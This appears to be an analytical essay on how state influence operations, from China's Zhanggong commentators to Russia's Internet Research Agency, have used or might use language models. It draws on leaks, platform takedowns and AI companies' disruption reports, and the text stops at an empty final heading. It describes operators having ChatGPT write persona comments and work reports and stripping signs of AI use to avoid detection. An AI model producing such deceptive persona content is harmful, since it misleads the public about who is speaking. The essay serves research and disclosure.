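# How state influence operations use language models, and what their earlier behaviour predicted

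## Influence operations and how they are observed and measured

An influence operation is a deceptive, coordinated attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. States ran such operations long before the internet. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union spread the false story that the United States government had made the virus that causes AIDS in a laboratory. Most operations now run online, through social media accounts, websites that imitate news outlets, and articles by invented writers that real newspapers publish. Operators usually post and write as personas, which are invented identities with a name, a photo and a history.

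Influence operations deceive people about who is behind a message, and the message can be true. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) deliberately left truth out of their definition of the term in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. An account that shares accurate news stories while posing as a worried local parent is still part of an influence operation if a foreign government runs it.

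### Who runs them, and for what

Ministries and intelligence services run some operations themselves. Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, ran fake pages and personas on social media from 2014 to 2019. Police forces run operations too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT polish regular progress reports on covert campaigns against critics of the Communist Party. Contractors run many of the others. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces a set of accounts to what was probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company whose clients include provincial governments.

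Some governments run standing commentator programs, in which staff or contractors post online as if they were ordinary people. China's is the best known. A "50c post" is a post that someone writes at the Chinese government's direction and presents as an ordinary citizen's opinion. As this example suggests, such programs can target a government's own citizens.

Influence operations have several goals. Some try to persuade people of a view, or to stir up people who already hold it. Others try to distract. Goldstein and colleagues explain that because attention is scarce, an operator who fills a discussion with other material can keep people away from an awkward subject without changing anyone's mind. Flooding is a crude form of distraction, in which an operator posts large amounts of material to crowd out a discussion without trying to win an argument. Harassment targets a handful of people.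 In 2021, for example, Twitter removed a network that supported Tanzania's government and filed false copyright complaints against activists to target their accounts. Another goal is placement, which means getting a real news outlet to publish an operation's article or story so that it gains the outlet's readers and reputation.

The effects of influence operations are hard to measure, so an operation can satisfy its funders for years while hardly anyone else notices it. Intelligence agencies have at times used this difficulty to exaggerate their own success for bureaucratic gain. The habit of reporting to superiors has continued since the Cold War. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian operators whom OpenAI banned that October seemed to use the chatbot mostly to write up their work for their superiors.

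### Labour cost, reach and effectiveness

Apart from its goals, an operation has three quantities that people often run together. Labour cost is the staff time and skill needed to write, translate, post, manage accounts and report. Reach is the number of real people outside the operation who see its material. Effectiveness is the change the operation causes in what people believe or do, and that includes frightening them into silence. A simple identity ties them together:

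total effect = posts × real views per post × effect per view

Because the three factors multiply, a very small one can cancel out a very large one. A language model directly affects only the first factor, by letting the same staff produce more posts or fewer staff produce the same number. If nobody sees the posts, producing ten times as many still has no effect.

Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, posted hundreds of pieces of content across hundreds of platforms between 2014 and 2019. Ben Nimmo, an investigator of such campaigns, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that real people appeared to have seen none of it, according to the transcript at openparliament.ca. There was one major exception, discussed below. A recent case more clearly isolates the effect of the account that posts the content. A user whom OpenAI connected to Rybar, a Russian media network, generated seven tweets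 from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under six different accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample, and X's counter cannot show how many views came from real people, but tweets from the same prompt got very different numbers of views depending on who posted them.

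Cheap text might still affect the other two factors indirectly. More fluent writing could persuade better, and more varied writing could help accounts survive longer before a platform catches them, but both effects need to be tested. What matters also depends on the operation's goal. Flooding relies largely on volume, so the quality of any single post hardly matters. In harassment, the only person who needs to see the posts may be the victim.

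The effect per view is the hardest factor to measure. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) strictly defines an effect as a change in behaviour measured against what would probably have happened without the operation. Clicks and shares fall well short of that standard. Goldstein and colleagues cite the AIDS story as a case where one can trace an operation's impact, because a 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans still believed the claim. But some of them might have believed something similar anyway, because the US Public Health Service had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades in order to study them, and the figure does not show how many. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares several systems for rating campaigns and finds that they also use different words for impact, including "effect", "degree" and "effectiveness".

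### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who cannot measure an operation's effects usually measure how far its material has spread. The standard tool is the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, proposed in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020) and refined in a chapter for a Carnegie Endowment handbook (2022). It measures how many communities see the material and how many platforms it is on. A community here is a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. The scale has six levels, modelled on the categories for tropical storms.

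| Category | How far the material has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots post a single message and retweet each other, and nobody else retweets them |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Secondary Infektion puts forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums and typically draws no response |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | In late 2020, tweets and videos from the pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage begin to spread among influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, the UK and Venezuela |
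| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically | In 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* embeds two tweets from Russia's Internet Research Agency in an article about a backlash against Starbucks |
| Five | A politician, celebrity or other prominent person amplifies it | In 2019 Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the UK opposition, unveils trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
| Six | It causes, or credibly threatens to cause, a policy response, violence or other action | Pakistan's government summons the Swiss ambassador over an event that the operation Indian Chronicles had staged |

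Nimmo calls his scale a measure of potential impact. An operation has failed with any audience that never sees its material, but being seen does not amount to success. He also advises applying the scale to individual moments rather than whole campaigns. One Spamouflage video from November 2020 was a Category Two because only a cluster of accounts with cartoon cats as profile pictures retweeted it. Another was a Category Five because Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers.

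A rating records the furthest an operation's content spread, which may be far beyond the reach of its typical posts. In 2025 a network of users, very likely spread over several countries, used ChatGPT to defend an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina. Its Facebook pages had a few hundred followers each, and a typical post drew fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI nonetheless put the operation at the low end of Category Four, because a few regional news sites had run its articles. The company's ratings for operations that used its models have ranged from Category One to Category Five, which it gave in October 2026 to a Russian campaign in Latin America. That campaign was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

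The scale suits operations that seek a large audience, but *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits others badly. The paper starts from a remark by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which reported in April 2025 on a firm that used fake personas to build relationships inside online communities, not to gain wide exposure. The same problem arises with harassment, since a campaign that drives one dissident off the internet may never leave Category One.

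### Leaked files, takedowns and disruption reports

Everything known about these operations comes from people who were not supposed to know, and they learn it in three main ways.

Leaked internal files are emails, budgets, instructions and progress reports that an insider or a hacker takes from an organisation. Two large sets matter most here, one from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in southern China, and one from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor. Such files are the best evidence on goals and labour cost, since they can show what managers asked for and how they divided the work. Their information on reach and effectiveness is mostly what staff told their superiors.

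Platform takedowns are another source of evidence. A social media company finds a network of fake accounts, removes it, and sometimes publishes the posts. In August 2019 Twitter released 3.6 million tweets from 940 accounts that it attributed to the Chinese state, and in June 2020 it released data on another 23,750 accounts. Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, describes his team's analysis of the first set in the Carnegie Endowment handbook. Accounts that had once advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment suddenly began posting in Chinese about the protests in Hong Kong. Wherever the accounts claimed to be, they posted during Beijing office hours. The team inferred that a proxy for the government had bought them on the market. Takedown data are the best source on reach because they show real posts and the engagement they got. However, they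 contain little evidence of who gave the orders, and they cover only the networks that a platform caught.

The newest source is the disruption report, an AI company's published account of users it banned for misuse and what they asked the model to do. OpenAI began publishing these reports in 2024 and was still doing so in October 2026, when it released *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The reports show what operators do while an operation is under way. In the June 2026 case, for instance, the contractor's staff asked for comments in the voices of ordinary Americans, code to automate logins across several platforms, and help polishing a work report on how to make Facebook personas look trustworthy. Investigators can then search for the generated text online and see what became of it. Much of what they find is routine. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes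 operators adding AI to their existing workflows and moving between several companies' models.

That last habit limits what any one company can see. A company also cannot see or stop the use of open-weight language models, even its own, because anyone can download and run them. The police-linked user's reports mentioned such models, and OpenAI could neither confirm nor refute many of that user's other claims. Outsiders occasionally find evidence in a prompt leak, where an operator mistakenly leaves an instruction to a language model, or the model's reply, in published text. Operators are learning to remove signs of AI use. The network that defended the alleged cult leader published at least one article almost exactly as ChatGPT had written it, but with the em-dashes taken out.

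Each source has its own bias, and a claim is safest where two of them agree.

### What researchers expected in January 2023

Goldstein and colleagues forecast how language models could change influence operations before there was much evidence of their use. The team, from Georgetown University, the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI, drew on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts. They grouped the likely changes into actors, behaviour and content, three categories that the disinformation researcher Camille François had introduced.

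"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" (2023) predicted changes in the actors, behaviour and content of influence operations. Cheaper text would bring in more propagandists of more kinds and favour firms that sell influence for hire. Campaigns would grow, and existing tactics, such as trying a message on one platform before spreading it to others, would become cheaper. New tactics could include articles tailored to each reader and chatbots that argue with people one at a time. Models could also write more convincingly than propagandists who know the target's language and culture poorly. Propaganda would become harder to find, because investigators often discover a network by its copied-and-pasted text, and a model can word every post differently.

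This forecast covers all three factors in the identity. More actors and larger campaigns mean more posts, harder detection could mean more views per post, and better writing could mean more effect per view. The evidence was uneven across the three. It included a field experiment in which researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half of them written by the language model GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics, and on others there was no detectable difference. This is decent evidence that the text could pass as human writing, but the experiment did not test whether strangers on social media would ever come across it.

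"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" lists four things a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience disposed to believe it. A better model supplies only the first. The paper presents most of its forecast as possibilities, and its one high-confidence judgment is that language models will be useful to influence operations in some way. It lists the date when easy tools for generating text would reach the public as an unknown, though ChatGPT had come out about six weeks before the paper.

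The forecast is dated, so it can be tested fairly. Older operations offer another test. Three of them relied on human staff for their writing: the Zhanggong commentators, the Internet Research Agency (which posed as Americans around the 2016 election), and the Social Design Agency. If their reach was limited by too little text, or by text too clumsy to convince readers, later operations with cheap, fluent writing should have reached more people. If they had plenty of posts but no audience, language models should have cut staff costs and left reach roughly unchanged. The operations that AI companies and researchers have exposed since 2024 can show which happened.

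However, nobody wrote those predictions down in 2014 or 2018. Anyone who makes them now knows how the later cases turned out and can easily pick out the features of the old operations that fit. A match between old and new operations is therefore weaker evidence than a forecast that came true.

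## China's government commentators at home: the leaked Zhanggong emails

In December 2014 an anonymous Chinese blogger called Xiaolan released an archive of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in the city of Ganzhou, in Jiangxi province. It held all the email that the office's account received in 2013 and 2014, and some that it sent. Journalists wrote about a few striking examples, but the rest went unstudied for years because it was a jumble of screenshots, spreadsheets, slides and forwarded messages. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) analysed the whole archive using hand coding and text-analysis software in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*.

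Journalists and most academics had described China's government commentators as ordinary citizens paid 50 Chinese cents (about 8 US cents) a post to argue with the government's critics. Estimates of their number ran from 250,000 to 2 million. Nobody making these claims had a set of posts they could trace to the program.

### Who wrote the posts

King and colleagues identified 2,341 relevant emails from February 2013 to November 2014, of which 1,208 contained the text of one or more 50c posts, 43,757 posts in total. In most of these emails, commentators sent the propaganda office copies of their posts to claim credit for completed assignments. The office then reported to offices above it.

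Government agencies wrote 99.3% of the posts. The propaganda office contributed about a fifth, and the rest came from more than 200 bodies across the district, including the commerce bureau, the sports bureau, the tax bureau, the court, and neighbourhood and village offices. The researchers looked for signs of bots and found that a specific, often identifiable person had written each post. They found no evidence that anyone received 50 cents, or any extra money, for the work. They guess that posting came with the job or counted in performance reviews. That is reasonable, but an office that collects posts would not necessarily handle payroll, so small payments could easily be missing from its emails.

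About 70% of the posts came with a note of where they had appeared. Of these, 53% were comments on government websites and 47% were on commercial platforms, mainly Sina Weibo, a service similar to Twitter.

### What they wrote

King and colleagues sorted posts into five categories. Taunting posts insult foreign countries or mock people in China who favour Western or democratic values. Argumentative praise or criticism takes a side on a controversial issue, often in reply to someone. Non-argumentative praise thanks the government for something specific, such as replacing mud-brick houses, without answering any critic. Factual reporting passes on news, such as a motorway being free over a holiday. Cheerleading covers patriotism, revolutionary martyrs, inspirational quotations and lines like "I love China".

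To see what the public believed about the 50c party, the researchers first collected posts by people whom other users had openly accused of belonging to it. Taunting and argument made up 65% of these posts. The accused included a comedian, a lawyer and a former chief economist of the World Bank, none of whom was likely to be a government commentator.

They then coded a random 200 of the leaked posts by hand and found no taunting or argument. A longer search through the archive turned up only a few examples. They used a program called ReadMe to estimate each category's share of the whole set without labelling posts one at a time. This matters because a program can label nearly every post correctly and still badly misjudge how common a rare category is.

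The leaked posts may have been a biased sample, because staff could have reported only the posts they expected the office to like and argued with critics the rest of the time. To check, the researchers found the 498 active Weibo accounts that appeared in the archive and downloaded all 167,977 of their posts. Arguments made up 6% of these posts, a higher share than in the leaked ones, which suggests that staff did report selectively, though not by much.

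To find commentators outside the archive, the researchers needed a rule that did not depend on the content of an account's posts. Some of the 498 accounts belonged to real people who mixed official posts with pictures of their children. Others existed almost entirely to post for the government. The researchers identified this second kind as accounts that had commented on or forwarded something from the district government's Weibo page and had ten or fewer followers. They found 829 more accounts in Zhanggong this way, then applied the rule to a random 100 of the 1,338 Chinese counties that had a propaganda department like Zhanggong's with a public website.

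| Category | Posts by accused users | Leaked posts | Everything on the leaked Weibo accounts | Single-purpose accounts in Zhanggong | Single-purpose accounts in 100 counties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taunting of foreign countries | 29% | near 0 | near 0 | 4% | 4% |
| Argumentative praise or criticism | 36% | near 0 | 6% | near 0 | 4% |
| Non-argumentative praise or suggestions | 22% | 14% | 23% | 22% | 9% |
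| Factual reporting | 8% | a few per cent | 20% | 16% | 18% |
| Cheerleading | 5% | 80% | 51% | 57% | 64% |

Cheerleading is the most common category in every set of likely commentator posts, and taunting and argument together never make up more than 8%. The 80% share in the leaked posts is unusually high because more than 18,000 of the 43,757 posts, about 41%, date from one holiday in April 2013 and praise dead heroes. Without them, cheerleading would make up roughly two-thirds of the leaked posts, close to its share in the county sample.

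### When they posted

The posts came in bursts. One coincided with Qingming, or Tomb Sweeping Day, when families honour their dead and some Chinese remember the people killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Local governments watch for protest at that time. Other bursts accompanied a campaign for President Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan, a major party meeting, and a new holiday for martyrs.

Two bursts of posts followed violence in Xinjiang, in China's far north-west. After riots in Shanshan in the summer of 2013, the Zhanggong office sent an email at 5.30 pm that called the incident terrorism and highlighted three popular posts about it. By 8 pm it had reported to the city that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as the China Dream and local economic development. In spring 2014, about 3,500 posts on good governance and people's livelihoods immediately followed an explosion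 at the railway station in Urumqi.

There are also signs that China's central leaders directed this work. In February 2014 Xi told senior officials to manage online opinion better. That month Zhanggong's commentators opened 156 accounts, up from an average of 7.7 a month. The researchers found a similar jump one to two months later among accounts they had identified elsewhere in the country.

### The survey

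The estimates for other counties depend on the account rule, so King and colleagues tested it by posing as ordinary users and sending account holders private messages on Weibo. Each message praised a comment the person had made and asked whether they had any experience of "public opinion guidance management" or online commenting. The phrase is official jargon that let commentators say yes without embarrassment. About 6.5% of recipients replied.

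Of the accounts that the rule had flagged across China, 59% said yes. So did 57% of known commentators from the leaked archive, and 19% of random users who did not interact with government pages and had more than ten followers. If true commentators say yes 57% of the time and everyone else 19%, the share of true commentators among the flagged accounts, *p*, satisfies 57*p* + 19(1 − *p*) = 59. This gives *p* slightly above 1, which sampling noise could produce if nearly all the flagged accounts belonged to true commentators.

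The test is ingenious, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers kept the sample size secret to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot calculate how far below 1 the true share might be. The comparison group also differs from the flagged accounts in an important way, because the researchers deliberately left out sincere enthusiasts who often comment on government pages. Such people might well claim "online commenting experience".

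### From one district to 448 million posts

The paper's most famous number is its estimate that the government writes about 448 million posts a year. The calculation has five steps.

1. Zhanggong's commentators reported 30,215 posts in the 365 days from 11 February 2013.
2. The rule finds 1,031 single-purpose accounts in the district, and 202 of them appear in the archive. If the archive holds the same fraction of posts as it does of accounts, the district's total is 30,215 × 1,031/202, or about 154,216.
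3. Zhanggong had about 290,000 internet users (62% of its population), so commentators wrote 0.531 posts per user.
4. Jiangxi province had about 20.05 million internet users, counting 62% of its urban and 27.5% of its rural residents. At 0.531 posts each, the province produced 10.65 million.
5. Dividing 10.65 million by 14.68 million internet users gives 0.7255 posts per user. Multiplying by China's 617.58 million users gives 448 million.

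Steps 4 and 5 use different counts of internet users for the same province. If both steps used the same count, it would cancel out, and the national total would be 0.531 × 617.58 million, or about 328 million.

The second step is also uncertain. The 202 accounts wrote only 689 of the leaked posts, under 2%, yet their number determines a multiplier of five for everything else. The estimate also depends on the year chosen. Some 60% of the 30,215 posts came from that Qingming holiday, and in the nine and a half months after the chosen year, Zhanggong reported posts at a little over half the earlier rate. Starting from that later period, and using one count of internet users, would bring the national figure below 200 million. The calculation also assumes that all of China posts as much per internet user as Zhanggong, although fewer than half of the country's 2,862 counties had the same kind of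 propaganda office with a public site. King and colleagues offer their assumptions for others to adjust and do not attempt a margin of error. The evidence supports a total in the hundreds of millions, but not a much more precise figure.

King, Pan and Roberts estimate that Chinese users wrote about 80 billion posts a year on commercial platforms, and that 212 million of these were 50c posts. They describe this as 1 post in 178, but that ratio matches all 448 million 50c posts, including comments on government sites. For commercial platforms alone, their figures give about 1 in 380.

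### Distraction and the censors

King and colleagues theorise that the commentators avoid arguing because their aim is to distract. Arguing keeps a subject alive and tends to make people hold their views more firmly, so changing the subject works better. In Harvard Magazine's *Fake social media posts aim to distract*, King compares this to ending a family row by suggesting that everyone goes out for ice cream.

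The theory also covers censorship. The same three authors had earlier found that Chinese censors leave up a great deal of criticism of officials and policies but delete posts that could bring people together in the street. According to Harvard Magazine, censors deleted even posts about rallies in support of the government. King and colleagues say such discussions have "collective action potential", meaning that they are linked to actual or possible crowds. On this account, the regime neither deletes criticism nor posts replies in controversial debates, but tries to stop discussions that might lead to gatherings by deleting posts and burying the subject under cheerful ones.

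The government tolerates criticism because central leaders have to supervise officials in thousands of counties and townships, and online complaints help them see who is doing badly. Arguing back or deleting complaints would spoil that information. King and colleagues also think Chinese people already know that others share their grievances, so one more complaint adds little danger, although a common idea about revolutions is that rulers fear people learning this. News of a protest is more dangerous because it gives people something to join.

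The timing of the posts gives this theory mixed support. The eight large bursts contain about 35,000 posts, but only the two that followed violence in Xinjiang, with about 13% of the posts, responded to an unexpected event. The others coincided with holidays, political meetings and propaganda campaigns. King and colleagues point out that officials fear protest on such dates, but an ordinary propaganda office would also post about martyrs on a day honouring martyrs. The burst after the Shanshan riots is much better evidence, because the emails show the office reacting within hours and posting about other subjects.

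### Are the bosses the real audience?

Two years earlier, Rongbin Han's *Manufacturing Consent in Cyberspace* (2015) offered a rival explanation. Han found that commentators mostly wanted to satisfy their superiors and did little to persuade anyone else. He drew on leaked documents, interviews and several years of watching Chinese forums for at least an hour on most days.

In 2008 the propaganda department of Hengyang, a city in Hunan province, ordered commentators to post 1,000 replies to one forum thread promoting a local campaign. It gave counties and bureaus quotas and named a responsible person in each. When too few replies arrived, a notice headed "Urgent Task" demanded at least 60 from every commentator. The thread ended with 1,115 replies. Almost all came within six weeks. After eight days with none, 23 more arrived within an hour. Han saw little sign that members of the public had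 joined in. A deputy director in the city's information office admitted that he had mobilised commentators for another event partly to win recognition from above.

Han found that pay varied more than the Zhanggong emails suggest. The city of Changsha began hiring commentators in 2004 at 600 yuan a month plus half a yuan a post, the source of the "50-cent" nickname. One party website in Hengyang capped payments at 100 yuan a month, and some government employees got no extra pay. Both accounts can be right, since local agencies set up their own schemes and copied one another.

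The two studies seem to conflict over what commentators post. During the 2013 trial of Bo Xilai, a fallen member of the party's top leadership, commentators flooded a news site with claims that the trial was fair. Han examined 396 comments under one report and found none that questioned the trial, while users in different provinces had posted identical sentences. Defending a disputed trial fits King and colleagues' category of argument better than cheerleading. But Han identified these commentators partly by their official tone. King and colleagues criticise this method as intuition, and it tends to find the commentators who are easiest to spot. Censors had also removed opposing comments, so the praise was not answering anyone. Still, the case shows that commentators sometimes address a controversial subject directly.

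Han's account fits some of the Zhanggong evidence better than distraction does. Commentators emailed copies of their posts to the office for credit, and more than half of the posts with a known location were on government websites, where a restless public is unlikely to look. King and colleagues accept that staff with little motivation might repeat familiar propaganda. The same cheerful posts could serve both superiors who wanted distraction and commentators who wanted to fill a quota.

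Neither study measured how the posts affected readers. King and colleagues say they cannot tell how distracting the posts were. Han thought the scheme often backfired, because users who spotted commentators came to suspect anyone who supported the government, including sincere supporters. In 2010 an audience member at a university threw a wad of half-yuan notes at a visiting provincial propaganda official.

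The Zhanggong emails also cover only one place and one period. King and colleagues suspect that the police and the Communist Youth League fabricate posts too, perhaps of other kinds. In China Brief (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk described a national system of "professional" and "grassroots" commentators and found that the authorities were increasingly directing it at audiences abroad as well.

### The state newspaper replies

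In May 2016 a reporter obtained an early draft of the paper, and within days thousands of outlets had covered it. On 21 May the *Global Times*, a newspaper published by the party's *People's Daily*, responded with a Chinese-only editorial, which King and colleagues translated sentence by sentence. The editorial gave the draft's estimate as more than 480 million posts, while ChinaFile's *The Chinese Trolls Who Pump Out 488 Million Fake Social Media Posts* gives the draft's figure as 488 million. The newspaper accused the researchers of confusing official information, state media and ordinary comments. It also defended "public opinion guidance", the party's term for steering what people say and read, as legitimate and necessary.

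King and colleagues read the editorial as a tacit admission that the commentators exist and that the archive is genuine, since it disputed neither. This reading goes slightly too far, because the editorial also complained that the researchers cited individual cases the newspaper could not verify, and said their picture was far from reality. King and colleagues consider that complaint deliberately vague. The archive's size and the many names, phone numbers and accounts they verified in it are better grounds for trusting it.

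King and colleagues tested the editorial's claim that Chinese society generally agrees on the need for guidance. Among comments on the newspaper's own site that expressed a view, they estimated that 82% supported guidance. On Weibo, 30% supported it and 63% were critical.

### Language models in the commenting business

Since the leak, a large industry has grown to support this work. In 2016 a central directive made government bodies at every level responsible for responding quickly to online controversies, and universities, courts, hospitals and tax offices began buying help. ChinaFile's *Message Control* analysed about 3,100 procurement notices and related documents from 2007 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed, in which Chinese authorities sought tools to track, manipulate or erase online speech.

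The best recent description of companies that sell apps for managing commentators is Ohlberg's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), a study for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. One app, whose name translates as "Army Dog", lets an administrator assign tasks, hand out talking points, time the comments and track who has posted what. Another firm advertises three main functions: monitoring staff, simplifying tasks and evaluating performance. The apps are designed for supervising commentators as employees, much as the Zhanggong office did by email. Their sellers call them "smart", and they automate some writing and posting, but they still depend heavily on people.

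Ohlberg reports that firms in this market are now building DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese language model, into their products or basing their own models on it, and some claim that this has improved their monitoring of public opinion. Systems that write and post comments without a person seem to be mostly in testing. She expects models to matter more for operations abroad, where staff who write good English or other foreign languages are scarce, than at home, where staff already write in Chinese.

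Chinese governments have been more open about other uses. A state think tank's report, which the Georgetown research centre CSET translated as *Research Report on Governance Modernization* (2023), lists more than 50 large models that provincial and local governments had deployed. The translators note that many of those governments wanted early warning of social disturbances. In March 2025 the city of Xiamen published 110 tasks for which its departments wanted AI. CSET's introduction to its translation of the list, *Notice of the Xiamen City Data Administration* (2025), describes most of them as spotting patterns and errors in bulk data, and several as intended for surveillance or predictive policing. National guidelines followed in October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration adopted guidelines for deployment and application of large-scale AI models* (2025).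 CSET's translation, *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, lists drafting replies to questions from the public among the uses they encourage.

None of this is covert commenting, though a city seeking vendors has little reason to advertise that it wants fake citizen comments. But Chinese agencies have often been open about using commentators, and local newspapers used to announce their recruitment. The public evidence therefore gives some support to the view that models have so far helped officials more with reading and summarising opinion than with writing it. Monitoring reports are a natural use. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at a state media research laboratory in Beijing, describe "Online Public Opinion Reports", which compile news and social media posts so that governments and companies can manage a crisis in time.

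### What the old behaviour predicts

The Zhanggong emails suggest that Chinese commentators would use language models to produce more cheerleading and more work reports rather than to argue. They avoided arguments even though any of them could have argued in their own language. If the regime wants to change the subject, a model that argues well is of little use to it. And if commentators mainly want credit from their superiors, they would use a model to meet a quota faster and describe the result more impressively.

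The two explanations differ on whether language models could lead commentators to argue more. King and colleagues' distraction theory implies that better writing should not change how often commentators argue, because the government does not want argument. Han argues that they write badly partly because nobody rewards them for doing better. A model would remove the effort of writing well, and the repeated sentences that gave commentators away would disappear. If superiors then asked for replies to critics, as they asked for praise of the Bo trial, staff could supply them with almost no effort. A rise in individual replies to critics would therefore count against the distraction theory.

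Using language models to write the posts should save little money. If a post takes five minutes to write, the 154,216 posts that King and colleagues estimate for Zhanggong would take about 12,900 hours a year, or roughly six full-time jobs spread over more than 200 agencies. None of those agencies could dismiss anyone as a result, because their commentators already have other work to do. Even if the government paid the rumoured 8 US cents for each of 448 million posts, the national bill would be about $36 million a year. Savings would be more likely where an agency pays outsiders by the post or needs people to write in a language its own staff do not know.

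## Russia's Internet Research Agency and the measured effect of its posts

Unlike the Zhanggong commentators, staff at the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, had to write in a foreign language and pass as citizens of another country. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with catering contracts from the Russian government, funded and directed the agency. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019), the Kremlin ordered the agency's interference in that election, which Moscow denies. Researchers have tried to measure how the agency's posts affected the Americans who received them, which is rare for an influence operation.

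### Staff, quotas and pay

The committee cites an estimate of 400 staff in 2015, working 12-hour shifts. Meduza (2018), a Russian news outlet, put the number at about 500. *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, a U.S. Department of Justice indictment from February 2018, alleged that the agency's monthly budget exceeded 73 million roubles (about $1.25 million) by September 2016. Prigozhin's companies sent the money through some 14 bank accounts and labelled it as payment for software. The budget covered a wider operation, Project Lakhta, which also targeted Russians, Ukrainians and EU citizens. The "translator project", the department that wrote for Americans, had just over 80 people.

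Ludmila Savchuk, a former employee, said that her quota for each shift was five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. By that count, over 90% of her required output were replies to other employees. Internal documents that hackers leaked in 2014 set different targets, including 50 comments a day on news articles and 50 tweets a day across ten accounts. Managers fined people who missed their quotas or copied old posts. They also tracked likes, reposts and changes in audience size.

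English-language staff earned up to 65,000 roubles a month, while another employee earned about 45,000. If all 80 people in the translator project earned the top rate, their wages came to 5.2 million roubles a month, about 7% of the total budget. Wages would be a larger share of spending on the American part alone, but writers were clearly not the main expense overall.

The Internet Research Agency worked to make its posts sound American. Two employees toured nine US states in June 2014 to gather intelligence. Staff received lists of American holidays, posted to suit US time zones, and read tens of thousands of comments to learn how Americans wrote online. Reviewers checked that posts looked authentic. Employees still made mistakes in English. In August 2016, using an American's stolen identity, they emailed grassroots groups in Florida that "the elections winner will be predestined by purple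 states". Many of the Florida groups the agency contacted still agreed to join its pro-Trump rallies.

### Aims and accounts

In May 2014 the agency's stated goal was to spread distrust of the candidates and the political system. In a February 2016 outline, it told staff to criticise Hillary Clinton and the other candidates except Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. That September a reviewer scolded the person running the Facebook group "Secured Borders" for posting too little criticism of Clinton. Later that year, the agency's personas urged Black and Muslim Americans not to vote or to vote for a third party.

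The agency did more than try to help Trump. The Senate committee found that most of the agency's content dealt with divisive subjects such as race, immigration and guns, and that its activity rose after election day, by 238% on Instagram and 52% on Twitter. The agency also organised two rallies in New York for 12 November 2016, one to support Trump and one to protest against him.

In *Troll Factories* (2018), Linvill and Warren sorted the agency's English-language Twitter accounts by what they posted between June 2015 and December 2017. They set aside 178 accounts that had tweeted too little to classify.

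| Type | Accounts | Tweets | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right Troll | 617 | 663,740 | Nativist and populist messages, support for Trump, attacks on mainstream Republicans |
| Left Troll | 230 | 405,549 | Messages about race and other identities, support for Sanders, attacks on Clinton |
| News Feed | 54 | 567,846 | Links to real local news, under names such as @TodayPittsburgh |
| Hashtag Gamer | 110 | 216,895 | Entries in Twitter word games, some of them political |
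| Fearmonger | 122 | 10,161 | An invented story about contaminated turkeys at Thanksgiving 2015 |

The News Feed accounts made up under 5% of the agency's accounts but produced about 30% of its tweets, mostly by linking to other people's journalism. A large share of the agency's tweets therefore required little writing.

Linvill and Warren describe the accounts as interchangeable parts, because managers shifted effort between types of account as events changed. In mid-September 2016 operators mostly worked on one type at a time. In the summer of 2017 the agency concentrated on Right Trolls and the other types fell quiet. Linvill and Warren could not tell what strategy lay behind the shifts. A shortage of staff time could also explain them, in which case a faster way to write posts would have let the agency run every type at once.

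### Output and claimed reach

The Senate committee counted over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets by the agency. The advertisements that dominated early news coverage cost the agency about $100,000 over two years, less than a tenth of its budget for one month.

The best-known figure for the agency's reach is Facebook's estimate that 126 million users could have seen at least one piece of its content over two years. The estimate counts someone who scrolled past a single post the same as someone who read the agency's pages every day. Twitter reported 288 million views over ten weeks, but one person could account for thousands of them. Neither figure shows how many posts a typical person saw, what else was in their feed, or whether they already agreed with the posts.

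*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure for Twitter that is closer to Facebook's. In its sample, 63% of users had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds during the eight months before the election, which would be about 32 million of 51 million American Twitter users. Most of those exposed received very few of the posts.

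### Who received the posts

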